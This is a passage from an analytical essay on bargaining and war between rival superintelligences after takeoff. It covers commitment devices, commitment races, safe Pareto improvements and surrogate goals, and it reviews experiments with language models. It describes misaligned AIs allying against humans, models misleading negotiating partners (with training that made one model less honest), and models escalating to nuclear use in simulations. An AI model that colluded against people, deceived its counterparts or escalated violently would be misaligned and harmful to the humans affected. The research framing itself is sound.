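*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) covers programs and any other device that fixes a player's move in advance, such as a contract or a lawyer with strict instructions. Conditional promises can easily contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will charge $50 less than the other, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each device respond to the other side's device rather than to the resulting move.

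In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive toward everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither gains by switching, so they cooperate even though, without lawyers, each would do better to be aggressive.

Clifton's list of the causes of war rests on a general theorem that covers any two-player game with a finite number of moves and no private information. The commitments are voluntary, because each player can still play without a commitment device.

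The outcomes players can reach this way include lotteries, which they can run without a third party. Players A and B each secretly pick 1 or 2. A gets the prize if the numbers match, and otherwise B does. A player that picks at random has an even chance whatever the other does. Larger sets of numbers allow other odds, such as 60–40. The players can even exchange their picks openly in encoded form if neither can break the code, though a rival superintelligence might be able to.

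In the two-period example, the theorem would let B bind itself to take only 0.2 in the second period, on condition that A bound itself not to attack. A would get 1.8 and B 0.2, which is better for both than war. However, Kalai and colleagues claim only to map the mathematical possibilities, and they leave open what happens when the devices are partly hidden.

### Cooperation between similar reasoners

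Some people think superintelligences could cooperate without reading each other's code or even communicating. The idea goes back to the 1960s, when Anatol Rapoport argued that two rational players in a prisoner's dilemma should cooperate. Each knows that the other is just as rational and faces the same choice, so each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion, and both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality".

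*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* extends the argument to AI. Poor reasoners go wrong in different ways, but there is only one truth, so reasoners should become more alike as they improve. Each superintelligence could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning. A plan to pretend to cooperate and then cheat would fail, because the others would reach the same plan and nobody would trust anyone.

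Whether A does better by holding fire depends on the chance, r, that B makes the same choice. With the payoffs in the table above, A can expect 0.5r + 0.1(1 − r) if it holds fire and 0.4r + 0.7(1 − r) if it strikes, so holding fire is better only if r is above about 86%. Two copies of one stolen model might be alike enough to reach that threshold, but two systems from different companies might not, especially if one is ahead and the other is catching up, since they would then face different choices.

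The calculation also assumes that A should treat its own choice as evidence of what B will do. Many decision theorists reject this because A's choice does not cause B's, and they conclude that A should strike regardless of what it expects B to do. Barasz and colleagues describe the claim that similarity alone is enough for cooperation as controversial, to say the least. They also quote the game theorist Ken Binmore, who argued that a rational player must be able to deal with opponents that reason differently.

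Two systems that agreed on every fact about the world could still fail to cooperate, because they might use different decision theories. Evidence from current models suggests that cooperation would not be automatic. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* cites a 2026 benchmark in which stronger reasoners defected more readily in one-shot games.

### Whether a binding deal could be ready in time

Tennenholtz's players hand their programs to a shared computer, which runs exactly what they submitted. Two rival superintelligences have no such computer. If they built one, they would have to trust it as much as the secure box for inspecting copies, and it would have to control the weapons outside. Without it, B could again show A one program and run another. Critch and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that each side can fully see the other's true operating procedures.

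A takeoff adds another difficulty because the systems keep changing. A might inspect B today and find that it firmly promises to take only 0.2 in the second period. By then B may have rewritten itself several times, and the promise is useless unless every later version inherits it. The rivals could try to avoid this by handing everything to a joint successor, but they would also have to build that successor.

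Clifton's worry about the time needed to design transparent successors applies to all this work, and the growth-ceiling example gives a rough idea of the deadline. When the leader reaches the ceiling, it has an 89% chance of winning a war that doesn't destroy both sides. With a 20% chance of mutual ruin, attacking immediately gives it a 71% chance of the prize. If it waits two weeks for a binding deal, its chance of winning a war that doesn't destroy both sides falls to 67%. The laggard could then expect 27% of the prize from a war and would accept no less in a deal, which leaves the leader with at most 73%.

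That is barely better than attacking at once, and it assumes that the laggard gives up everything that peace saves. If the leader sees more than about an 11% chance that the deal will fail and they will fight anyway, it should attack immediately. After about 15 days, even a deal certain to hold comes too late. If the chance of mutual ruin is 10% instead of 20%, the deadline is about eight days.

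## Incompatible demands and preferences that favour conflict

Two rivals that hide nothing and keep every promise can still end up at war, because each may commit to a demand before it learns what the other has demanded. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) gives an example in which two AI systems each build a successor that will always insist on 60% of a disputed resource. Each system can check what the other has built only after a delay, and by then the demands add up to 120% and neither successor can back down.

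### When a tough demand is the best choice

Suppose A and B are equally strong and a war has a 40% chance of destroying both, so war is worth 0.3 to each. Each can either be tough, binding itself to demand 60% of the prize, or stay flexible. A flexible side accepts 40% from a tough rival and splits the prize evenly with a flexible one. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B flexible | B tough |
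|---|---|---|
| A flexible | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| A tough | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.3 |

Game theorists call this Chicken, after a contest in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. If A estimates the chance that B will be tough as t, being tough is worth 0.6(1 − t) + 0.3t to A, and being flexible is worth 0.5(1 − t) + 0.4t. Being tough is therefore better for A whenever t is below one half.

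If each side thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the other will be tough, each expects 0.5 from being tough and about 0.47 from being flexible. Both therefore commit to being tough and fight a war worth 0.3 to each, although each would have got 0.5 if both had been flexible.

Making war more destructive doesn't remove the problem. Even if war were certain to destroy both sides, a side would still do best to be tough if it put the chance of a tough rival below 20%. A greedier demand can also strengthen the case for being tough. If the tough demand is 65%, a side that gives way keeps only 35%, hardly more than it expects from war, so being tough is the better choice unless the chance of a tough rival is above 75%.

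Disclosure doesn't ensure that the two sides' demands will be compatible, because neither can reveal a demand it hasn't chosen yet. One side could explain how it will choose, but its choice may depend on what it expects the other to choose.

### Commitment races

If B sees that A has already committed to demanding 60%, B's best reply is to accept 40%. A could demand more, since B prefers any share above 30% to war. The side that commits first can therefore get almost 70%.

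Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that the advantage of committing first could push AI systems to commit before they have thought enough. In Chicken, the first driver to throw the steering wheel out of the window wins, but if both do it at once, they crash. The argument concerns agents that judge actions only by their expected consequences. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to any credible threat unless they worry about their reputation.

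Even systems that only want to protect themselves could end up in conflict in this way. In Kokotajlo's example, two systems each decide to punish bullies severely but define bullying differently. One defines it as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

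The two standards can produce very similar divisions. Suppose A's utility equals its share, B's utility is the square root of its share, and both get nothing without a deal. The Nash solution gives A 66.7% of the prize, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 61.8%. If A binds itself to the first standard and B to the second, they go to war over the difference, which is less than 5% of the prize.

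One objection is that superintelligences would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that they would want to learn more before committing, but the fear of being second would make them commit sooner than they otherwise should. Another objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. Kokotajlo answers that an AI system can bind itself by altering its code and may have less reason to care about its reputation. With only two superintelligences, there may be no third party whose opinion matters.

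In this argument, a side commits "first" only if the other side learns of its commitment before making its own. Otherwise, even if the leader commits three weeks before the laggard exists, the laggard has no reason to give way. The laggard could refuse to look for the leader's commitment until it has made its own, but if both sides do this, they are again choosing blindly, as in the table.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) initially argued that a superintelligence could resist a rival's influence just by not simulating that rival before committing. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining claim is that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between demands from escalating into disaster.

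Kokotajlo describes the original argument as "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held". It shows how a race could arise but doesn't estimate how likely one is. Better inspection tools might make such a race worse. Macé and colleagues note in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that readable code might make aggressive commitments more credible, and therefore more attractive.

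### Backing down and refusing threats

DiGiovanni doubts that it is enough, to prevent conflict, for A to demand 60% unless B turns out to have made an incompatible commitment. If B knows that A will back down, B can bind itself to 60% without risk, so A may prefer a commitment that it can't revoke.

Clifton suggests layers of commitments instead. If the first demands clash, the systems try a second bargaining procedure, then a third if that fails. The two sides would still have to agree on the procedures, and a harmless fallback makes being tough more attractive in the first place. Suppose a clash between two tough sides leads to a fair lottery, worth 0.5 to each. Being tough is then worth 0.6(1 − t) + 0.5t, which is always 0.1 more than being flexible. A side that had expected its rival to give way would lose by accepting such a fallback.

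Another approach is to adopt a decision procedure that never gives in to threats. If B knows that A will fight rather than accept less than half, demanding 60% would get B 0.3 from war instead of 0.5 from an even split. Clifton mentions a softer policy, proposed by Yudkowsky for agents with different standards of fairness, in which A sometimes accepts an unfair demand, but not often enough to make it profitable. If A accepts B's 60% demand with probability 0.65, B can expect 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.495, slightly less than from an even split. The demand then leads to war 35% of the time instead of always.

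Such a policy deters B only if B knows about it before committing. If B has already bound itself because it expected A to give way, A's refusal leads to the war it was supposed to prevent. The policy also needs a standard of fairness, and Kokotajlo's two bully-punishers fight because their standards differ. It remains unresolved whether a decision procedure can deter threats without being vulnerable to rivals that commit because they misjudge it.

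### Safe Pareto improvements

If the two sides can't agree on a fair split, they might still agree to make a clash less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way they bargain that leaves neither worse off, however they would have bargained without it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries that both want a desert containing oil.

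Each country appoints a commission to decide whether to demand the desert or leave it to the other, and whether to send the army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both commissions will choose to arm. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war worth −3 to each. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1.

The countries now give their commissions new instructions:

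- Don't use the army.
- Demand the desert or leave it to the other country, whichever seems best.
- Treat a clash between two unarmed demands as if it were worth −3, although it is really worth 1 to each country.

| What the commissions choose | Old result | What they believe is at stake now | Real result now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
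| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each commission follows the scores in its instructions, so the commissions needn't be deceived. Those scores match the ones in the old game, so the commissions should make the same demands as before. If they would have gone to war, they now have a harmless dispute, and otherwise nothing changes. Neither country has to predict what the commissions will do.

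The third instruction prevents the problem that painless fallbacks cause. If the commissions valued a clash at its real worth, both would always make a demand, and a country that expected 2 would get only 1.

For example, in the old game's symmetric equilibrium, each commission makes a demand with probability one quarter. War breaks out one time in sixteen, and each country gets 0.75 on average. If the commissions behave the same way under the new instructions, the average rises to 1.

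Each country must make its instructions depend on the other's, since otherwise one could send its army against an unarmed rival. Oesterheld and Conitzer do this with a test from Tennenholtz's programs, which checks whether the two countries' code matches. A country whose code doesn't match can be held to a payoff of 0, so neither gains by switching to different code as long as the old way of playing gave it at least 0 on average.

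The result assumes that the commissions never choose an option when another is better whatever the rival does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is plausible for an ideal reasoner, but trained AI systems might treat a real war and an imaginary loss of the same size differently.

### Surrogate goals and renegotiation

To guard against threats, an AI system can give its successor an additional goal that nobody really cares about, such as preventing simulations of clouds. The successor then responds to a threat to simulate clouds just as it would to a threat against its original goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld first proposed a version of this idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it "surrogate goals" in 2017.

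Suppose B would normally threaten to destroy A's factories, but A has adopted a new goal of protecting clouds. If A is just as likely to give in to a threat against clouds, and carrying it out would take B slightly fewer resources, B prefers to threaten clouds. If A refuses and B carries out the threat, A loses nothing it originally cared about. This works only if B can verify the new goal and A doesn't become less willing to give in because the threat is harmless to its original goals.

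DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) develop renegotiation, which leaves goals unchanged, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. Each program makes its usual demand, and if the demands clash, each proposes a less harmful outcome. If the proposals match, the programs take that outcome.

DiGiovanni gives an example in which two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. A demands 50%, while B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. With renegotiation, they make the same demands but agree that, if these clash, each will attempt a takeover without the device, which is still a fight but a less destructive one. Under stronger conditions, renegotiation can leave each side at least as well off as if it had accepted the other's demand, so A would get at least 20% and B at least 50%. A simulated war can also serve as the fallback if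 both sides bargain as though the war were real.

These methods usually require each side to see how the other makes decisions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study commitments that can be checked afterwards from the players' actions. In one scheme, the players first promise what real action each combination of moves in a "token game" will trigger, then write down their moves.

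Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add payments between the players. In their version of Chicken, a crash is worth −9 to each player, swerving alone gives 1 against 5 for the other, and if both swerve, each gets 3. The second player can also concede completely, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never choose this alone, but it produces the largest total. The players can use that extra value to raise every result halfway toward 5:

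| Original result | Result in the token game |
|---|---|
| −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the first player wins the token game, for instance, the second concedes and receives a payment of 3, which leaves the first with 5. Because the token game has the same structure as the original, the players should make the same choices in it. Even a player who is sure of winning has no reason to object.

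This works because the usual peaceful results waste something. But in the 60% example, every peaceful split already uses the whole prize, so raising one side's share would lower the other's. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's theorem then implies that no token game with payments can be a safe Pareto improvement. These rivals would need another method, such as changing their representatives' goals.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested the methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Token games with payments allowed improvements much more often than earlier methods. But we can learn little from random payoffs about how often the conditions would hold between two superintelligences.

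### Why both sides might not adopt one

A new way of bargaining can improve on the old one without being the option each side likes best. DiGiovanni describes three ways an agreement to use it could fail. A rival that takes part may raise its demands because clashes have become less harmful, while one that refuses to take part may bargain harder against a side that is willing. The sides may also insist on different improvements, which recreates the original bargaining problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that payments tend to make this last problem harder, because the sides can then also argue over how to divide the gains.

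One safeguard against higher demands is for each side to show it would demand the same amount if the other refused to take part. The 2024 paper gives conditions under which both sides would choose the same improvement, assuming they commit independently, can verify what the other would have done in other circumstances, and don't expect a rival that opts out to punish them for taking part. DiGiovanni says one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

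Surrogate goals may work only if a system adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments. A hasty demand in the first days after takeoff could therefore rule out a better arrangement later. So could a developer's rule that forbids an AI from ever changing its goals.

DiGiovanni expects advanced systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but does not consider this overwhelmingly likely. In April 2026, DiGiovanni reported that current models were mostly poor at reasoning about these improvements. By the middle of the year, the Center on Long-Term Risk had posted a brief report on its first tests of whether models would make commitments that rule them out (*Summer Update 2026*, 2026).

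### Spite and refusal to forgive

Everything so far assumes that both sides see a destructive war as a loss. Clifton uses the term "conflict-prone preferences" for attitudes that make an agent less averse to war, including spite, unforgivingness and love of risk. Like love of risk, spite narrows the bargaining range, because a spiteful side counts its rival's losses as its own gains.

Suppose each side's utility is its own share minus s times its rival's share. As in earlier examples, war has a 20% chance of destroying both sides, and if it doesn't, A wins 60% of the time.

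| Spite, s | Lowest share A accepts | Highest share B lets A have | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0 |

At s = 1, each side cares as much about its rival's losses as about its own gains, and the range disappears. If A cares only about keeping B's share low, no deal is possible even when B isn't spiteful. A would accept only a deal that leaves B less than the 0.32 B expects from war, and B would refuse it.

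Spite can also defeat attempts to make conflict less harmful. Replacing war with a 60–40 lottery for the whole prize would raise B's expected share by 0.08 but A's by 0.12. If B's spite is above two thirds, B dislikes A's gain more than it values its own, so it prefers the war.

An unforgiving agent would rather punish a rival forever than compromise. If two such agents prefer different settlements, they behave as if they had made incompatible commitments. Neither chose to make one, so giving them more time to think before committing wouldn't help.

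### How training might produce such preferences

Clifton's main suggestion is that training could reward systems for doing better than their opponents. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to make its opponent lose 3. This sabotage lowers the agent's own score by 1 point but increases its lead over the opponent by 2, so it is rewarded if training is based on the lead rather than the score. An agent trained this way for long enough might come to value the opponent's loss for its own sake.

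The pressure towards spite is strongest in contests between two agents. If training instead compares an agent with the average of 99 others, making one of them lose 3 points lowers that average by only about 0.03, so it isn't worth giving up a point to do so. Ranking models against each other rewards spite only if a model can lower a competitor's score.

Evolutionary game theorists have studied how natural selection can favor spite and aggression toward outsiders. Clifton argues by analogy that AI training could favor them too, but presents no experiment in which it did. A system might also learn such preferences from human data, if it copies people's behavior in conflicts without correcting for biases those people wouldn't endorse on reflection.

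The Center on Long-Term Risk studies how spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness emerge in language models, and in 2026 decided to focus this work on malevolent personas. Even if a model can adopt a spiteful persona, its spite might not persist as it becomes superintelligent, because it may redesign itself or build a successor. However, a system that valued its rival's losses for their own sake would have little reason to remove that preference.

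## What experiments with present AI systems show about bargaining and escalation

Researchers have begun to test parts of this theory on language models. In their experiments, models haggle with hidden price limits, write programs that read each other, and lead rival states through simulated nuclear crises. The stakes are mostly imaginary, and newer models have surpassed many of the ones tested.

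### Haggling with hidden limits

In the simplest model of war, A doesn't know what B would accept, makes a tough offer and risks a fight. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) studies a peaceful version of this problem. Two copies of a model haggled over groceries, with a limit on the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would take. For up to six rounds, both sides named a price and sent a message at the same time. They traded once the buyer's bid reached the seller's price. Five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba played 80 trials in each of four conditions, in which both sides, only the buyer, only the seller or neither knew the other's limit.

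The AI models made a deal in at least 97.5% of trials in every condition. This is only weak evidence that hidden information is harmless, because a tough opening offer carries little risk when five more rounds follow. In the model of war, by contrast, B's first refusal starts the fighting.

The less-informed side got most of the gains, the opposite of what standard theory predicts. When only the seller knew both sides' price limits, the buyer got 58 to 70% of the gains, depending on the model, and the seller got 62 to 68% when only the buyer knew them. The less-informed side often opened with a price its rival could not accept, then conceded a lot but still finished ahead. Miceli-Barone and colleagues compare this ignorance to committing to a tough position.

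The informed side also tried to mislead its rival. Another model rated its honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) through 1 (misleading but technically true) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest), and the average scores were between 1.0 and 1.3.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to maximize its own profit. Training it as a buyer or as a seller moved prices in its favor by 35 to 47% of the available gains. It also made the model less honest, although nothing in the training rewarded deception. When the model trained against itself in both roles, it closed fewer deals than before, which in some conditions wasted up to 14% of the available gains. This gives some support to Clifton's concern that training can make agents worse at avoiding conflict. The reward depended on the model's own profit and not on its lead over the other side, so the result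 isn't evidence of spite.

Other tests also found that models make poor use of what they know about a rival. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), all 13 negotiating agents got less from their deals when given useful hints about the other side. The leading models' beliefs about their counterparts didn't become more accurate over ten rounds. In the supply-chain negotiations of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), deals took 2.98 rounds on average, although ideal bargainers would have needed 1.25. High-demand buyers sometimes posed as low-demand buyers, as theory predicts, but did so least in the condition where theory predicts it most.

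### When full disclosure backfires

If hidden information causes conflict, revealing it should help. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. They told every agent to maximize its own gains and varied how much information it had about the others. Partial disclosure gave an agent only the others' rankings of the goods or, in an auction, the order of the traders by value and cost. Full disclosure gave it the exact figures.

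In the trading game, two agents swapped goods in 90 markets. In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each named one price, with no chance to revise it. The table gives the share of the possible gains that the participants achieved.

| Game | Model | Partial disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
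| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The auction losses look like a mild form of the incompatible demands in Chicken. The auction still matched buyers with sellers who could profitably trade. But sellers who knew how much buyers could pay asked for more, most buyers offered less, and many pairs failed to agree on a price. Full disclosure also lowered auction results for all six pairings of different models tested.

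A third game was closer to the bargaining model of war. A buyer and a seller took turns making offers for one item, and got nothing if they failed to agree. With four messages, full disclosure raised GPT-5.1's rate of agreement from 70% to 93%, but the deals' average fairness score fell from that of a 70–30 split to roughly that of a 94–6 split.

When talks were limited to two messages, one side made a single offer and the other accepted or refused it. Under full disclosure, a GPT-5.1 seller got 97% of the gains when it made the offer and 0.4% when it responded. This is why a strong B may refuse to prove its strength. Longer talks made the division more equal for most models, but not for Grok 4.7.

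Full disclosure worked much better when the information went to a mediator that looked for the trade with the largest total gain and let either agent refuse it. This result favors schemes like the secure box for inspecting copies, but it doesn't show how two rivals could come to trust such a mediator. Exact figures also helped nearly every model when there were ten goods to trade, because good trades were harder to find.

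Erdogan and colleagues averaged over many markets but did not measure how much a model's answers vary across repeated runs of the same market. A failed deal in these games means only a missed trade, while a failed deal between superintelligences could destroy one or both of them.

### Readable programs and binding promises

Cooperation through readable code requires each side to predict what the other's program will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 human-written programs for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was correct about 88% of the time, or 84% when random strings replaced all the names in the code.

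In the earlier example of surprise attack, A should hold fire only if B is more than about 86% likely to do the same. If B reads A's program, predicts A's move and copies it, 88% accuracy is just enough for peace, but 84% is not. Newer models would probably predict more accurately, but a superintelligence would be much harder to read than a short program.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the Chinese model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. In each of ten runs, the copies wrote new programs ten times, reading the rival's previous program each time. Copies told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. The programs examined each other's code most at the start, and later ones mostly responded to how the rival had behaved.

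The players met repeatedly, so they could punish cheating in the next round and had little need to read each other's code. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a first strike that leaves the victim unable to respond. It also rests on the assumption that each side saw the program its rival would actually run.

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* replaces code with strategies written in ordinary prose, which a language model interprets. The model can then recognize that two strategies make similar promises of conditional cooperation, even if they don't match exactly. But both sides have to trust the model.

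*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* tests another approach, in which agents can commit to a joint plan. Each agent proposes what it will do, sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit. The plan is binding only if everyone commits. Agents trained this way earned higher rewards in several social dilemmas than agents trained by standard methods. The game enforced every promise, however, so the experiments don't show how two superintelligences could make their promises binding without an outside enforcer, which is the hardest part of the problem.

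Language models can also write their own contracts, in formal terms or everyday language. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) tests this on a new set of bargaining tasks and finds that models do poorly when the two sides have unequal positions.

### Agents with different ideas of fairness

An older experiment suggests one reason unequal positions cause trouble. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) used a game in which two players must choose the same option or get nothing. If both choose the first option, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose the second, each gets 2. A player that wants the largest total chooses the first option, and a player that wants to help whoever is worse off chooses the second. Both principles are reasonable, but if the players follow different ones, both get nothing.

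One study paired simple agents that had been trained separately. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the prisoner's dilemma, the agents usually cooperated. In unequal games, pairs that had learned the same idea of fairness did slightly worse than agents trained together, while pairs that had learned different ideas of fairness did much worse.

Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accept several standards of fairness and switch when a rival seems to be following a different one. These agents failed to coordinate only when they had no standard in common. But a flexible agent could be drawn into following whatever standard a rigid rival preferred. In the example, the player that could have had 4 would settle for 2, much as the flexible side gives way in Chicken.

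The agents knew each other's payoffs and chose from a short list of standards that the researchers had written. Two superintelligences might invent new standards, or reach a shared one through argument.

### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the most detailed of the recent crisis simulations, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the model whose action was changed knew it was an accident.

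| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use or worse | Games with a strategic nuclear threat or worse | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident made an already extreme choice worse. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when it was losing.

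After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but at higher levels it went further than announced at least 60% of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won six out of eight. This fits the logic of preventive war, but the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

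In every game about a shift in power, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance changed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because in one scenario the rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. The scoring also encouraged conflict, because every game ended with a winner and a model therefore had little to gain from a compromise that left both sides reasonably well off.

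Similar reasoning did not guarantee peace. When Claude played a copy of itself, nuclear weapons were used on turn 4 and the game was over by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns. However, the copies had different roles and could not verify what their opponent would do.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, instead asked eight models for advice on single decisions. The models answered multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios, with different countries and wordings, giving 380,560 responses. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its responses. The models recommended threatening to use them in 8 to 22% of responses, depending on the model.

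When a model received the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and not in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31% of responses) than when advising the United States (10%).

The language a model reasons in can change its decision. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a strategy game and told them that their leaders expected them to win. They could launch a nuclear strike against an opponent that couldn't retaliate, and the prompt didn't mention civilians or ethics. Each model played every version 30 times. When its side was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and never in Japanese. In the English version, it launched in 93% of runs when also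 told to do all its reasoning in English, and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese.

All three studies tested GPT-5.2. The model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of responses to Jensen and colleagues' escalation questions, used nuclear weapons in 64% of Payne's games, and launched in at least 93% of runs in every version of Touchent's game. Because one model's results varied this much between studies, we can't use any of these percentages to estimate how likely an AI system is to start a war.

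### Which results might apply to superintelligences

The results most likely to apply to superintelligences are those that follow from the structure of a game. A side that makes a final offer and knows the least its rival will accept can take almost everything. Two sides that must make demands simultaneously may both ask for too much. A rigid agent can exploit a flexible one. Theory predicts all three outcomes for ideal bargainers, and the experiments show that they also happen with imperfect ones.

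Greater ability may not solve these problems. In the trading game, full disclosure reduced the total gains of GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, but increased those of GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3, which are generally weaker models from the same companies. The stronger models may have been better at taking a larger share from the other side. Three pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and a much more capable agent might foresee the loss and agree on a better procedure first.

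The models' mistakes are less likely to carry over to superintelligences. A superintelligence would presumably use what it knows about a rival, notice when it was being misled, and make the same decision whether it was working in English or Japanese. The uninformed side's advantage in the grocery experiment would probably disappear, and hidden information would then matter as theory predicts.

Role-play is a particular problem for the crisis studies. A model that advises North Korea may be predicting what North Korea would do rather than showing how it would act on its own goals. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject the listed options in a sample of questions, a quarter of the responses on behalf of China cited China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Touchent presented the decision as a game partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear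 strike. Some tests have been run in the real world, but under friendly conditions. Erdogan and colleagues describe one at Anthropic in which Claude agents made 186 deals for about seventy people, who then exchanged the goods.

Prompts that push a model toward winning are partly realistic, since a misaligned superintelligence might want the whole universe just as strongly. But the prompts also define what counts as winning, and they often leave out settlements that both sides should, in theory, prefer. In 14 of 24 responses about arms control from the same sample of questions, models rejected both listed options and proposed cooperating under certain conditions.

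Shared training data could make the results too optimistic or too pessimistic. Most of the experiments pair a model with a copy of itself or with models trained on much of the same text. The shared text may give them common ideas about a fair split that two superintelligences would lack after rewriting themselves. It also gives them the same Cold War strategists to imitate, and in Payne's games Gemini explicitly argued that it could gain by seeming irrational.

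## Dividing the world between them

Two superintelligences that choose to divide the world rather than fight over it have to agree on what they are dividing, how much each gets, who checks for cheating, and what happens if one of them cheats.

### The terms of a partition

In the first weeks after takeoff, the resources worth dividing are chips, power plants and factories. In the long run, the main thing to divide is space, which holds nearly all the available matter and energy. The two divisions depend on each other. If A and B split the galaxies evenly but A keeps 90% of the chips, B's half is nearly worthless, because A can probably overpower B before B's first probe leaves the solar system.

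Tomasik's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) argues that space is easiest to divide before anyone sends out self-replicating probes. The rivals could assign each side its own region, or load every probe with the same compromise goals, which would be closer to a merger. They may not have long to decide, because Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to the galaxies beyond it.

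Distance makes cheating hard to detect. Tomasik imagines an assembly at the center of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies 110 million light-years across. Delegates sent as radio signals from the edge would take 55 million years to arrive, and the assembly's decisions would take just as long to travel back. Inspectors might not help, since whoever controls the galaxy they visit could destroy them. Tomasik suggests that both sides keep a presence in every galaxy so that each can check the other locally. But this also puts the rivals close together, where a surprise attack is easiest.

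The penalty for a breach has to be larger when monitoring is poor. Suppose a party that cheats would gain 0.1 of the prize if undetected and nothing if caught. If monitors catch 80% of attempts, a penalty of just over 0.025 of the prize makes cheating unprofitable. If they catch only 10%, the penalty has to exceed 0.9 of the prize, which is more than most cheats would have to lose. No penalty works if the breach makes the cheat too strong to punish.

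### How strength sets the shares

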